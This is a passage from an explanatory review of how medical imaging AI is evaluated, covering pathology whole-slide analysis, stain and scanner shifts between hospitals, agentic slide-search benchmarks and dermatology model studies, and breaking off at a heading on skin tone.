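These scores measure whether a model can name a labelled part of the eye, not whether it can find disease. When Qin and colleagues asked models whether a retinal photograph showed a particular condition, the best one was right 58.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

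Qin and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that medically adapted models did not outperform general ones at diagnosis. LLaVA-Med scored 38.8% on those yes/no questions, well below chance. On a second task, choosing between cataract, glaucoma, diabetic eye disease and a healthy eye, it scored 36.3%, the highest of any model tested. Guessing would give 25%, and InternVL-2.0-8B scored 36.2%, so this result doesn't show that LLaVA-Med is better at diagnosis either.

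## Pathology: whole-slide images, staining and the search for the diagnostic region

A scan of a large tissue slide can measure 100,000 by 80,000 pixels, or 8 billion in all. A CT scan of 300 slices, each 512 by 512 pixels, has about 79 million, roughly a hundredth as many. Most image models accept only small pictures, often 224 by 224 pixels, so software cuts slides into squares called tiles or patches. Covering this slide would take about 160,000 tiles of that size.

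Much of a slide is bare glass, which software usually discards first. Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*, cut slides from six collections into overlapping tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, producing about 9,000 to 88,000 tiles per slide, depending on the collection. The number also depends on magnification. Most clinical scanners work at 20× or 40×, according to Wang and Odabachian, and doubling the magnification quadruples the number of pixels. The file stores the slide at several zoom levels, so a pathologist can look over the whole tissue and then zoom in on a suspicious area, as with a microscope.

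A 224-pixel tile at 20× covers an area about a tenth of a millimetre across. It shows dozens of cells in detail but often not a whole gland, and some diseases change how the glands are arranged more than how the cells look.

### From tiles to a diagnosis

The first stage is usually a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on millions of tiles without diagnostic labels. It turns each tile into a list of numbers, called features, that captures what the tile looks like. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* describes a procedure in which researchers then train a second, smaller model on the features to predict something about the patient or the tumour, such as tumour grade or a mutation.

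The second model has to merge thousands of feature lists into one. A common method is a weighted average:

slide features = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

Here h₁ is the feature list of the first tile and a₁ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. The model learns which tiles to give a high weight. To train it, developers need only the diagnosis for each slide, so nobody has to outline the tumours by hand.

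The weights matter because a cancer may occupy very little of a slide. Suppose a slide has 10,000 tiles, 50 of them with cancer, and a model gives the cancer tiles a score of 0.9 and the others 0.1. The plain average is 0.104, barely above the 0.1 of a healthy slide. Taking the highest single score avoids this, but then one wrong score can determine the diagnosis. A model with a specificity of 99.99% on single tiles, which wrongly flags one healthy tile in 10,000, would still raise about 16 false alarms on a healthy slide of 160,000 tiles, so nearly every healthy slide would be classified as cancerous.

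A test on pre-cropped images hides both difficulties, because the disease fills the frame and there are few healthy tiles to raise false alarms. Multi-Med's pathology questions have this limitation. Rammal, Mohy U Din and Alam (2026), in *Revolutionizing dermatopathology using AI in skin diagnostics*, report that a network classified two kinds of mole correctly in 99.0% of carefully selected patches but only 52.3% of unselected ones, which is close to guessing. They also report 92% for whole slides, so combining many tiles may make up for some errors on single ones. The review attributes overlapping figures to two different papers, so the details are uncertain.

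### Searching whole slides and whole scans

*MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH* (2026) introduces MedFlowBench, which tests this search directly. A vision-language model acts as an agent, operating the software that specialists use, 3D Slicer for radiology scans and QuPath for tissue slides. It must scroll or zoom through the complete study, answer a question, and submit evidence such as the key slice or the tumour's coordinates. In one breast case, the agent looked over the slide, zoomed in on a suspicious area, recorded its position and reported atypical ductal hyperplasia, an abnormal growth of cells in a milk duct.

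The benchmark scores the answer alone and then the answer with its evidence. It uses fixed rules to compare the evidence with expert annotations that the agent can't see. For the second score, the agent keeps its marks for the answer if the evidence passes and gets zero if it doesn't. Some tasks also have a separate score for location. The table shows results, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two models that took both the radiology and the pathology tasks.

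| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro: answer | With evidence | Location | Gemini 3 Flash: answer | With evidence | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of brain tumour (MRI) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Response to treatment (two brain MRI exams) | 0.37 | 0.08 | – | 0.30 | 0.07 | – |
| Lung cancer (PET/CT) | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Breast disease (slide) | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
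| Cancer spread to lymph nodes (slide) | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.53 for its radiology answers and 0.30 for its pathology answers. When scoring also counted evidence, the averages were 0.32 and about 0.14. Radiology looks easier by either measure, but when evidence counts, its advantage comes entirely from the brain tumour task. These tumours stand out on the scan, and the model located nearly all of them. On the other two radiology tasks, the model averaged 0.44 for answers and 0.11 with evidence, slightly below its pathology score of about 0.14. The evidence rules differ between tasks, so small differences mean little.

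An agent can earn marks for its answer without finding the tumour. The lung task awards a fifth of a mark for each of five facts, including the type and grade of the cancer, and a model that knows which types are common could guess some of them. An agent can also point to the right place and still answer wrongly. On lymph nodes, GPT-5.4 mini had the highest location score of the four models that took the pathology tasks, at 0.39, but scored only 0.16 for its answers, which had to include the size category of the largest tumour deposit.

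On the lung scans, Gemini 3.1 Pro's location score rose from 0.21 to 0.48 and its score with evidence from 0.14 to 0.22 when it could call VISTA3D, software that outlines tumours and organs automatically. Tools that needed several correct steps were less reliable. In repeated attempts to align two MRI exams, only 3 of 10 runs completed the expected sequence. VISTA3D works on 3D scans, so the gain is weak evidence of how much a similar tool would help on slides.

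Even this benchmark leans towards radiology, with results for 14 models on the radiology tasks and four on the pathology tasks. None of the four is an Anthropic model or a medically adapted model. All 14 predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may search better.

### How preparation changes a slide's appearance

Pathology slides differ from radiology scans in the search for the diagnostic region, and also because people have to make a slide before a scanner can photograph it. The standard stain, H&E, combines haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, with eosin, which turns most other structures pink.

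| Step | What varies | Effect on the image | Nearest counterpart in radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation: chemicals preserve the tissue | Delay, duration and chemical used | Shrinkage; dyes take differently | None |
| Sectioning: a technician cuts a very thin slice | Thickness, folds and tears | Thick slices look darker, and cells overlap | Slice thickness on CT |
| Staining | Recipe, dye batch and timing | Colour and contrast | Injected contrast dye, loosely |
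| Scanning | Light, lens, sensor and image software | Colour and sharpness | Differences between scanners |
| Magnification | Usually 20× or 40× | A cell's size in pixels | Pixel spacing |

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) adds differences in how doctors take the biopsy. A pathologist learns nothing about the disease from any of these differences, but they can considerably change a model's output.

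*Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) measured the effect of the scanner alone on software that finds dividing cells, using 200 breast cancer cases from four scanners. The F1 score, which balances the share of dividing cells found against the share of detections that are correct, averaged 0.683 for models trained on images from the same scanner as the test images and 0.325 for models trained on images from one other scanner. A laboratory that bought a new scanner could therefore have seen its software's F1 score fall by about half. The study used a standard detector of its time, before pathology foundation models were common.

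A public collection called PLISM allows a more controlled test of newer models. Its makers stained 46 types of human tissue with 13 versions of H&E and scanned every slide on seven scanners, producing 91 slide images. Software then aligned the images, so a tile from one has a known counterpart in all the others. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used PLISM to test seven pathology foundation models. Each model had to match a tile to its counterpart from a different scanner or stain among 256 candidates, where guessing would succeed 0.4% of the time.

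Before any adjustment, the models found the right tile 75% to 98% of the time when only the scanner changed and 56% to 83% of the time when the stain changed. Stains were harder partly because the same slide can go through seven scanners, but each stain needs a fresh slice of tissue, and neighbouring slices do not contain exactly the same cells.

### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

A model can use these differences as a shortcut. For example, The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour slides, has tissue from more than 140 institutions, but each of its source codes stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A model trained on the collection could score well by recognising where a slide came from, and the shortcut would fail at a hospital whose slides were not in the collection.

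Kömen and colleagues built PathoROB, a benchmark of about 100,000 patches from 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, to measure the problem. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of them work, simple classifiers could identify the hospital from a foundation model's features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a model labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

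PathoROB's main measure is the robustness index. For each patch, it looks at the patches whose features are most similar (the nearest neighbours) and compares two numbers:

robustness index = SO ÷ (SO + OS)

SO is the number of a patch's neighbours that have the same biological class but come from another hospital. OS is the number that have a different class but come from the same hospital. The formula leaves out neighbours that match the patch in both respects or in neither. If a tumour patch has 15 neighbours that are tumours from other hospitals and 10 that are healthy tissue from its own hospital, the index is 15 ÷ 25, or 0.6. A model that groups patches purely by biological class would score 1, and one that groups them purely by hospital would score 0.

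*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 foundation models tested by Kömen and colleagues scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on the index. The lowest score is below 0.5, so for that model the hospital outweighed the biology. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) used an earlier version of the index, on a different scale, and found that biology outweighed the hospital in only one model, Virchow2.

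### Reducing the hospital effect

Developers can reduce the effect of stain and scanner differences without building a new model. In the PLISM experiment, researchers also trained small additions to each of the seven networks, equal to less than 5% of its parameters. The training made the features of matching tiles from different stains and scanners more similar, and those of tiles from different places less similar. The researchers held back two scanners and three stains for the test.

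| Model | PathoROB index, before → after | Right tile, new scanner | Right tile, new stain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 → 0.836 | 86% → 99.5% | 70% → 90% |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 → 0.888 | 87% → 99.5% | 68% → 91% |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.907 | 94% → 99.7% | 76% → 91% |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.908 | 75% → 99.1% | 56% → 88% |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 → 0.906 | 98% → 99.5% | 83% → 92% |
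| Virchow | 0.815 → 0.890 | 76% → 99.7% | 60% → 93% |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 → 0.909 | 85% → 99.1% | 70% → 90% |

Which model was initially the most robust depends on the measure. Virchow2 had the highest index, while H-optimus-0 was much better at matching tiles. The measures differ because PLISM changes only the stain and scanner, while PathoROB's slides also differ in everything else that varies between hospitals. The improved figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, and the matching test used new stains and scanners but the same pieces of tissue.

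Raising the index did little to improve tissue recognition on PathoROB's own data, where average accuracy in classifying patches by their nearest neighbours changed by half a percentage point at most. All seven models scored higher on a separate set of 38 slide classification tasks, but on another benchmark several models' confidence matched their accuracy less well. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar gain in the index from a different procedure, with the average for ten models rising from 0.72 to 0.87.

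Some models already cope fairly well with differences in staining and scanning. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, ran controlled experiments on soft-tissue tumours, which are rare and varied in appearance. They describe the robustness of three foundation models (UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN) as encouraging, particularly when the training slides included a few with different stains. A laboratory may therefore need only a few of its own slides to adapt a model, just as the Moorfields-DeepMind system needed only 152 scans to adapt to a new eye scanner.

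A high AUC is not enough to show that software will work with a new scanner. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a scanner that raised every slide's score by 0.1 would leave it unchanged. With a fixed cut-off, however, more healthy patients would test positive. A study cited in the PLISM paper compared identical slides on different scanners and found that AUCs stayed stable while scores shifted. To find out whether staining caused a change, a laboratory could use the protocol proposed in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026). It simulates staining differences of a measured size and records how the model's performance changes.

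### General models against pathology models

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether general vision-language models are also influenced by which hospital a slide came from. Each question shows a reference tile and two candidates, and the model has to choose the candidate that is biologically more similar to the reference. In the hard version, the right answer shows the same kind of tissue from a different slide or institution, while the wrong answer shows different tissue from the reference tile's own slide or institution and so often has matching colours. Guessing would score 50%, and a model that went by colour alone would score far less.

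They tested five pathology foundation models, six general vision-language models and six other general image models. For models that produce features, they counted the candidate whose features were closer to the reference's as the model's choice. The vision-language models were given the reference and both candidates and answered a written question.

| Collection | Right answer comes from | Best pathology model | Best vision-language model |
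|---|---|---|---|
| HER2ST, breast | Another slide | 46% | 57% |
| CCTGS, bowel | Another slide | 72% | 75% |
| TIGER, breast | Another slide | 23% | 46% |
| CAMELYON16, breast cancer | Another institution | 64% | 73% |
| TCGA, lung | Another institution | 44% | 59% |
| BEETLE, breast | Another institution | 57% | 58% |

The vision-language models led on all six collections, though by only one point on BEETLE and three on CCTGS. Their absolute scores were also weak. On TIGER, all of them scored below 50%, so they too tended to choose the tile from the same slide.

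When all three tiles came from the same slide, the order reversed and the pathology models were best. Virchow2 scored 73.5% on HER2ST, compared with 46% when the right answer came from another slide. The pathology models can evidently tell the tissues apart, but differences between slides affect their results more than differences between tissues do. A developer who tested models only within slides would have picked the type that did worse across slides.

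Some of the vision-language models' lead came from the prompt, which told them to concentrate on cells and tissue structure and ignore staining. With a minimal prompt, Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 70.5% to 66.8% on CAMELYON16, still ahead of the best pathology model at 64%, while GPT-5 Nano dropped from 59.0% to 55.5%. A model that only outputs features cannot take such instructions. Zhang and colleagues also tested the image-reading part of three of the vision-language models on its own. On the lung slides, the complete Qwen3.5 scored 59% and its image-reading part 41%. Much of the advantage therefore came from comparing the images as instructed.

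The test is also harsh on pathology models, because developers rarely diagnose from raw distances between features. They usually train a classifier on the features, and it can learn to disregard those that reflect the hospital if its training slides come from enough hospitals. The result matters most for searching an archive for similar cases, where a system may rely on distances directly. It doesn't show that GPT-5 Nano would diagnose a slide better than a classifier built on Virchow2.

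Researchers disagree on whether more training data would make models more robust. Kömen and colleagues found that models with more training data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.69 across 20 models, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*. Zhang and colleagues saw no such benefit among their five pathology models and suspect the training method instead. A comparison of five models could easily miss a real trend, so the larger study is the better guide on this point.

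### Rare findings in stomach and bowel biopsies

A model can also fail when its training data did not include the disease. *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (Dippel et al., 2024) covers stomach and bowel biopsies from the Charité hospital in Berlin, where ten common findings make up about 90% of cases. The other 10% contain 56 conditions, including many cancers, and most of the 56 are too rare to supply enough training examples.

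Dippel and colleagues therefore trained a network only on the common findings and had it flag anything that looked different. They used tissue from other organs, such as kidney and prostate, as examples of what looks different. The network scored every patch of a slide, and the slide's score was the average of its most unusual 10% of patches. This way, a small abnormal area can affect the slide's score, but a single odd patch can't determine it. The study used 5,423 slides, including 200 Charité slides with rare findings.

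The AUC was 0.950 for stomach and 0.910 for bowel. At a second hospital, in Munich, with a different type of scanner and no retraining, it was 0.945 and 0.859. The stomach result fell only slightly, though Munich supplied only 28 stomach slides with rare findings. The researchers varied the colours of the training images and standardised the stains, which was critical to maintaining performance.

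The two Charité AUCs look similar, but the software would save much more work on stomach cases than on bowel cases. If the cut-off is low enough to catch every rare finding, the software could clear 36.2% of the stomach cases without a pathologist, but only 4.2% of the bowel cases. Two bowel conditions caused most of this difference. One is a harmless brown discolouration, and the other is spirochaetosis, an infection that appears as a faint fringe of bacteria. Without them, the bowel figure rises to 22.3%.

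These percentages are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same slides they used to calculate the savings. Even if the method missed none of 200 such cases, its true miss rate could be as high as about 1.5%, and the missed cases could include cancers. The method is better suited to telling pathologists which slides to read first than to reporting healthy biopsies unaided.

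### What a radiology test could have revealed

Radiology tests can expose the search problem if they use whole scans. MedFlowBench's lung and follow-up tasks showed the gap between answers and evidence at least as clearly as the slides did. The brain tumour task alone would have hidden that gap, and so would a benchmark like RadLE, in which someone has already chosen the image. But a CT scan has about a hundredth of the pixels of a large slide, and finding a lung tumour doesn't show that an agent would recognise a few abnormal cells.

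A radiology test could also have revealed that models learn to recognise which hospital an image came from. Kömen and colleagues point out that technical differences between sites affect radiology too, and a chest X-ray model can learn to recognise the markers that a hospital places on its images. A developer who had seen this would have good reason to check tissue slides. But the test would not show the size of the effect in pathology, because X-rays and CT scans have no stain, and in the PLISM experiment differences in stain caused more trouble than differences in scanner. A radiology test also can't show which pathology foundation model is the most robust, since these models are made for tissue tiles and would not normally be included.

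Radiology has many rare diseases, so a radiology test could show that a model fails on conditions missing from its training data. But it would not have revealed a failure on spirochaetosis, which pathologists themselves usually need a special stain to identify.

Changing the scanner can change a model's answer in both pathology and radiology, but the effect is easier to isolate in pathology. A laboratory can put the same slide through seven scanners, as PLISM's makers did, and attribute any change in the answer to the scanner. Radiologists can't easily do this with patients, because each extra CT scan adds radiation and the patient will have moved between scans.

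## Dermatology: skin photographs, benchmark scores and hospital cases

Dermatologists can easily photograph a mole several times without harming the patient. In *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking*, Chiou, Omiye and colleagues (2024) used repeated images to measure how much the photographer's choices matter. They collected 1,290 lesions (areas of abnormal skin) from 796 patients at two US health systems. For most lesions they took one photograph from 30 cm, one from 15 cm and one dermoscopy image. They tested four published AI systems on the biopsied lesions.

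DeepDerm, the only one of the four trained on both photographs and dermoscopy images, detected 17% of the cancers in photographs taken from 30 cm, 30% in photographs taken from 15 cm and 37% in dermoscopy images. A lesion covers a quarter of the area in a picture taken from twice the distance, so the 30 cm photographs probably had too few pixels of it. ModelDerm, trained only on photographs, did worse on dermoscopy images.

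Radiology departments control most of the things that vary in a skin image.

| What varies | Skin image | CT scan |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Any phone, a clinic camera or a dermoscope | A hospital scanner with a set protocol |
| Light | Daylight, household bulbs or a flash | The scanner produces its own X-rays |
| Distance and framing | Whoever holds the camera decides, and clothes or furniture may be in view | The patient lies on a table, and the file records sizes in millimetres |
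| Orientation | Usually no right way up | Standard |
| Colour or brightness | Changes with the light, the camera's software and the patient's skin tone | Fixed Hounsfield scale |

Software developed on dermoscopy images can perform much worse on phone photographs. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* (Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier with four diagnostic classes, developed on two established lesion collections, one of them HAM10000, a set of 10,015 dermoscopy images. Its F1 score, averaged over the classes, was 74.3% on similar images and 54.9% on smartphone photographs from another collection. The AUC held up better, as it did when researchers compared slide scanners in pathology.

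Dermoscopy images also vary by source. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review, reports that the best algorithm in a 2019 international challenge had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each diagnosis) of 82.0% on familiar images and 58.8% on images chosen to be closer to clinical practice.

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) pooled published studies and found an AUC of 0.90 in specialist clinics, 0.85 in community care and 0.81 with smartphones. These settings differ in the conditions photographed as well as the camera. Specialist clinics see many suspicious moles, while people at home photograph more rashes and infections. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* cites earlier work by Rikhye and colleagues that identified the mix of conditions,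 more than image quality, as the main source of error when dermatology AI moves between clinicians' and patients' photographs.

### Biopsies and opinions

Doctors rarely biopsy a lesion that looks harmless, so biopsy results exist mainly for suspicious ones. In MIDAS, doctors biopsied 1,046 of the 1,290 lesions, and the main analysis left out the other 244.

This selection makes software look worse at recognising harmless lesions than it would be in ordinary use. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 harmless moles and biopsies the 50 that look suspicious. If a program correctly clears 40% of those 50 and 98% of the other 950, its specificity is 40% on the biopsied moles and 95% on all of them. ADAE, one of the systems in MIDAS, had a specificity of only 13.1%, with a sensitivity of 96.9% for melanoma. The difficulty of the lesions can't fully explain this low specificity, because the dermatologists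 who ordered the biopsies had a specificity of 80.0% when they judged whether a lesion was malignant. However, they had also examined the patient.

Selection affects sensitivity differently, because a melanoma that no doctor suspected was never biopsied and is missing from the test. Testing a program on biopsied lesions can therefore show how many of the cancers that doctors noticed it also finds, but not how many it would find among those they missed.

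When a lesion has not been biopsied, researchers usually rely on dermatologists' opinions of the photograph for the diagnosis. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) compared such opinions with biopsy results. Three dermatologists looked at 656 photographs of biopsied lesions, and their majority vote identified 71% of the cancers. A model scored against those opinions would lose marks for recognising any of the other 29%.

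Dermatologists also disagree with each other. The study of patient-captured images used 78 cases that three dermatologists had reviewed. It compared each dermatologist with the other two, then compared three AI models with the same two.

| Measure of agreement with two dermatologists | Third dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any listed diagnosis matches one from either | 74.4% | 68.4% | 56.8% | 55.1% |
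| First choice matches their combined first choice | 28.6% | 29.1% | 21.8% | 17.1% |

On the stricter measure, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the two dermatologists about as often as a third dermatologist did. The figures are low partly because the scoring treats fungal infections of the foot and groin as different diagnoses, and partly because the 78 cases were harder than average. Without dermatologists' scores on the same images, a score of 29% could mean that a model is poor or that it is as good as a dermatologist.

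The models' confidence did not help identify the difficult cases. On average, each model rated its confidence in its first diagnosis at 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5, and these ratings barely tracked the dermatologists' (correlations of 0.05 to 0.18). A clinic that sent only the low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore miss many of the cases that dermatologists find hard.

### Hospital cases from Yale

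*Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on 5,811 dermatology consultations, with 46,405 images, from the Yale New Haven hospitals between 2014 and 2023. A consultation usually starts when another doctor asks a dermatologist about a patient. One request described only an itchy, bumpy rash on both arms and legs, which the dermatologist diagnosed as prurigo nodularis, a condition with hard, itchy lumps. The researchers could link the text of these requests to 2,351 cases.

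The images are ordinary photographs, not dermoscopy. Jiang and colleagues asked each model for the three most likely diagnoses. Top-3 accuracy is the share of cases in which any of the three matched the dermatologist's diagnosis, as judged by a second language model, GPT-4o. Its judgments largely matched those of dermatologists on a sample of the answers. The researchers used about 2,000 cases from the hospital collection and from each of three public ones: DermNet (an online skin atlas), Fitzpatrick17k (images from online atlases) and SCIN (photographs from the public).

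| Model | DermNet | Fitzpatrick17k | SCIN | Hospital, images only | Hospital, with the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42.25% | 32.35% | 48.60% | 24.65% | 38.93% |
| MedGemma-4B | 26.55% | 20.00% | 39.50% | 13.35% | 28.75% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.5 (2B) | 7.70% | 4.15% | 20.25% | 8.25% | 21.45% |
| LLaVA-Med 1.5 | 5.50% | 8.10% | 7.75% | 4.10% | 27.45% |
| SkinGPT-4 | 2.55% | 3.10% | 11.05% | 1.50% | 6.10% |

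The paper's abstract compares GPT-4.1's 24.65% on hospital images with 42.25% on public benchmarks, but the 42.25% comes from DermNet alone. GPT-4.1's hospital score is 8 points below its Fitzpatrick17k score and 24 below its SCIN score. The size of the drop therefore depends on the benchmark, and InternVL even scored twice as high on the hospital images as on Fitzpatrick17k, though its scores were low on both.

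GPT-4.1 did best on SCIN, which consists of patients' own photographs, so phone cameras alone can't explain the fall. But SCIN may be easier to score well on, because up to three dermatologists each listed up to three diagnoses, which gives a model more chances to match one.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the hospital cases were harder because more patients had severe or complex disease, many conditions could look alike, and the photographs had uneven lighting, several lesions or distracting backgrounds. Severe disease made up 44% of the hospital cases and 19.6% of DermNet. GPT-4.1 was right on 28.6% of the non-severe hospital cases and 19.5% of the severe ones. By a rough estimate, it would have scored about 27% if the hospital had had DermNet's share of severe cases, so severity accounts for only about 2 points of the 18-point gap. The particular diseases and the photographs could both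 explain the rest, but the study's data aren't enough to separate their effects.

The study used the dermatologist's diagnosis as the reference standard and had no human readers, so it did not measure how often another dermatologist would reach the same diagnosis from the photographs alone. RadLE, by contrast, tested radiologists and models on the same images.

### The effect of the referring doctor's request

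All five models did better when they also received the request. The researchers separated requests that suggested a diagnosis from those that only described the problem. Sometimes a model answered correctly without the request but incorrectly with it, which the table counts as a lost answer.

| Model | Description only: accuracy without → with request | Right answers lost | Diagnosis suggested: accuracy without → with request | Right answers lost |
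|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% → 32.2% | 32.8% | 23.1% → 46.6% | 23.0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 12.9% → 22.4% | 38.9% | 14.2% → 37.1% | 42.0% |
| LLaVA-Med 1.5 | 3.7% → 19.0% | 56.8% | 4.5% → 36.9% | 70.7% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.5 | 7.4% → 11.6% | 74.7% | 7.4% → 32.7% | 58.8% |
| SkinGPT-4 | 1.9% → 3.2% | 84.2% | 1.0% → 9.5% | 66.7% |

LLaVA-Med got fewer than one case in twenty right from the images alone but more than a third right when the request suggested a diagnosis, so most of those correct answers must have depended on the text. A benchmark that reported only the score for images and requests together would have made the model look much better at reading skin images than it is.

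The accuracy figures add up only if the percentages of lost answers, up to 84% for SkinGPT-4, are proportions of the cases a model had got right from the images. Jiang and colleagues instead describe them as the proportion of cases in which the request made the result worse. SkinGPT-4 got very few cases right from the images, so it lost the correct answer in only about 1.6% of all cases. For GPT-4.1, requests that only described the problem made a correct answer wrong in about 8% of all cases and corrected a wrong one in about 16%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

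The study concludes that misleading requests are a danger, but it doesn't measure the effect of a wrong suggestion directly, because it groups requests by whether they suggested a diagnosis, not by whether the suggestion was correct. Multi-Med's false-suggestion questions test this more directly, since the physician's answer in them was always wrong.

### Urgent cases

The researchers also tested whether the models could identify patients who need to see a dermatologist quickly. They used a list of severe conditions, such as necrotising fasciitis (a fast-spreading infection that destroys tissue) and toxic epidermal necrolysis (a drug reaction in which the skin comes away). They counted a case as flagged if the model's diagnoses included a close match to a condition on the list, so the models did not have to judge urgency themselves.

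| Model | Images only: sensitivity / specificity | With the request | With requests that suggested no diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.4% / 73.2% | 59.1% / 59.5% | 55.8% / 62.1% |
| MedGemma-4B | 45.6% / 61.1% | 60.6% / 51.9% | 54.6% / 53.3% |
| LLaVA-Med 1.5 | 23.2% / 74.7% | 64.5% / 49.2% | 51.5% / 52.0% |

With the full request, LLaVA-Med had the highest sensitivity (64.5%), but it also flagged half of the patients who had no severe condition. Flagging patients at random gives a sensitivity and specificity that sum to 100%. With requests that suggested no diagnosis, LLaVA-Med's sum was 103.5%, barely better than chance.

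GPT-4.1 did somewhat better. Given the request, it would flag 26 of the 44 severe cases among 100 hospital patients and miss the other 18. It would also flag 23 of the 56 patients whose cases were not severe. About 53% of the flagged patients would be severe, compared with 44% of all patients, so flagging would be little help in deciding whom to see first.

GPT-4.1's sensitivity for severe disease was higher on hospital images than on the three public collections, where it ranged from 16% to 21%. Its specificity was lower on the hospital images, at 73% compared with 90% to 92%, so its sensitivity was probably higher because it named serious diseases more often for the hospital patients.

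Three dermatologists also rated some of the open-weight models' answers. Correct and incorrect answers differed most in how specifically they described the relevant features. On hospital images, MedGemma's descriptions averaged 4.25 out of 5 for correct answers and 1.23 for incorrect ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models fail mainly at visual perception, not reasoning. But the dermatologists rated whether a description fitted the correct diagnosis, so a description that supported a different diagnosis would nearly always score low, whatever caused the mistake.

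Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that dermatology staff took some of the photographs, so the images may be better than those an emergency department would send. They did not give the models laboratory results, medication lists or earlier notes, and they did not test advice on treatment. They also say that five models can't represent the whole field. GPT-4.1 came out in 2025 and the others are small or older, so the scores don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

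### Doctors and AI on skin lesions

In June 2026, Anriot and colleagues published a study in *JAMA Dermatology* with much higher scores. LaGrego (2026) reports in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that 652 physicians and three AI models diagnosed lesions from a set of 1,117 cases. Each case had at least one ordinary photograph, one dermoscopy image and details of the patient and the lesion. The physicians and models chose among nine diagnostic categories. Each physician reviewed 100 randomly assigned cases, while the AI models reviewed all 1,117, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Foundation AI Model Surpasses Early-Career Dermatologists but Falls Short of Experts*.

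| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physicians with over 10 years of dermoscopy experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, a skin foundation model, with dermoscopy images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm with photographs and patient details as well | 66.3% |
| All physicians, on average | 65.9% |
| Physicians with less than 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| Older convolutional neural network | 56.7% |

The older network and PanDerm are both specialised image models, but their scores differed by 15.5 points on the same cases, so a result from one generation of software can be a poor guide to how the next will perform. PanDerm scored two points below the most experienced doctors, a small difference that the researchers nonetheless report as statistically significant.

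On the simpler question of whether a lesion was malignant, PanDerm's specificity was 94%, against 65% for the physicians. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82. This implies a sensitivity of about 70%, meaning that PanDerm missed about three in ten malignant lesions at the chosen cut-off. The expert dermatologists had the highest sensitivity.

PanDerm's 72.2% and GPT-4.1's 24.65% come from very different tests.

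| | Jiang and colleagues | Anriot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Hospital patients with any skin disease, 44% of them severe | Skin lesions, including rare and difficult ones |
| Images | Ordinary photographs | Dermoscopy, with ordinary photographs |
| Answer | Three diagnoses in free text, from all skin diseases | One of nine categories |
| Models | Vision-language models, four of them open-weight | Image models built for dermatology |
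| Human comparison | None | 652 physicians |

A random guess among nine categories is right about 11% of the time, while one among hundreds of skin diseases is hardly ever right. Dermoscopy also shows structures that an ordinary photograph doesn't, and a lesion in the middle of the frame is easier to find than a rash among hospital tubes and sheets. Neither study tested the other's models, so the 48-point difference doesn't show that specialised models are better than general ones.

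More information did not always help. All five models in the hospital study improved when given the referring doctor's request, but PanDerm did worse when it also received photographs and patient details. In the study of patient-captured images, details such as age and symptoms raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with the dermatologists on all four measures, by up to 7 points, but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's on all four. The doctor's request may contain the answer, while a patient's age and the site of a rash only narrow the possibilities.

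### Skin tone

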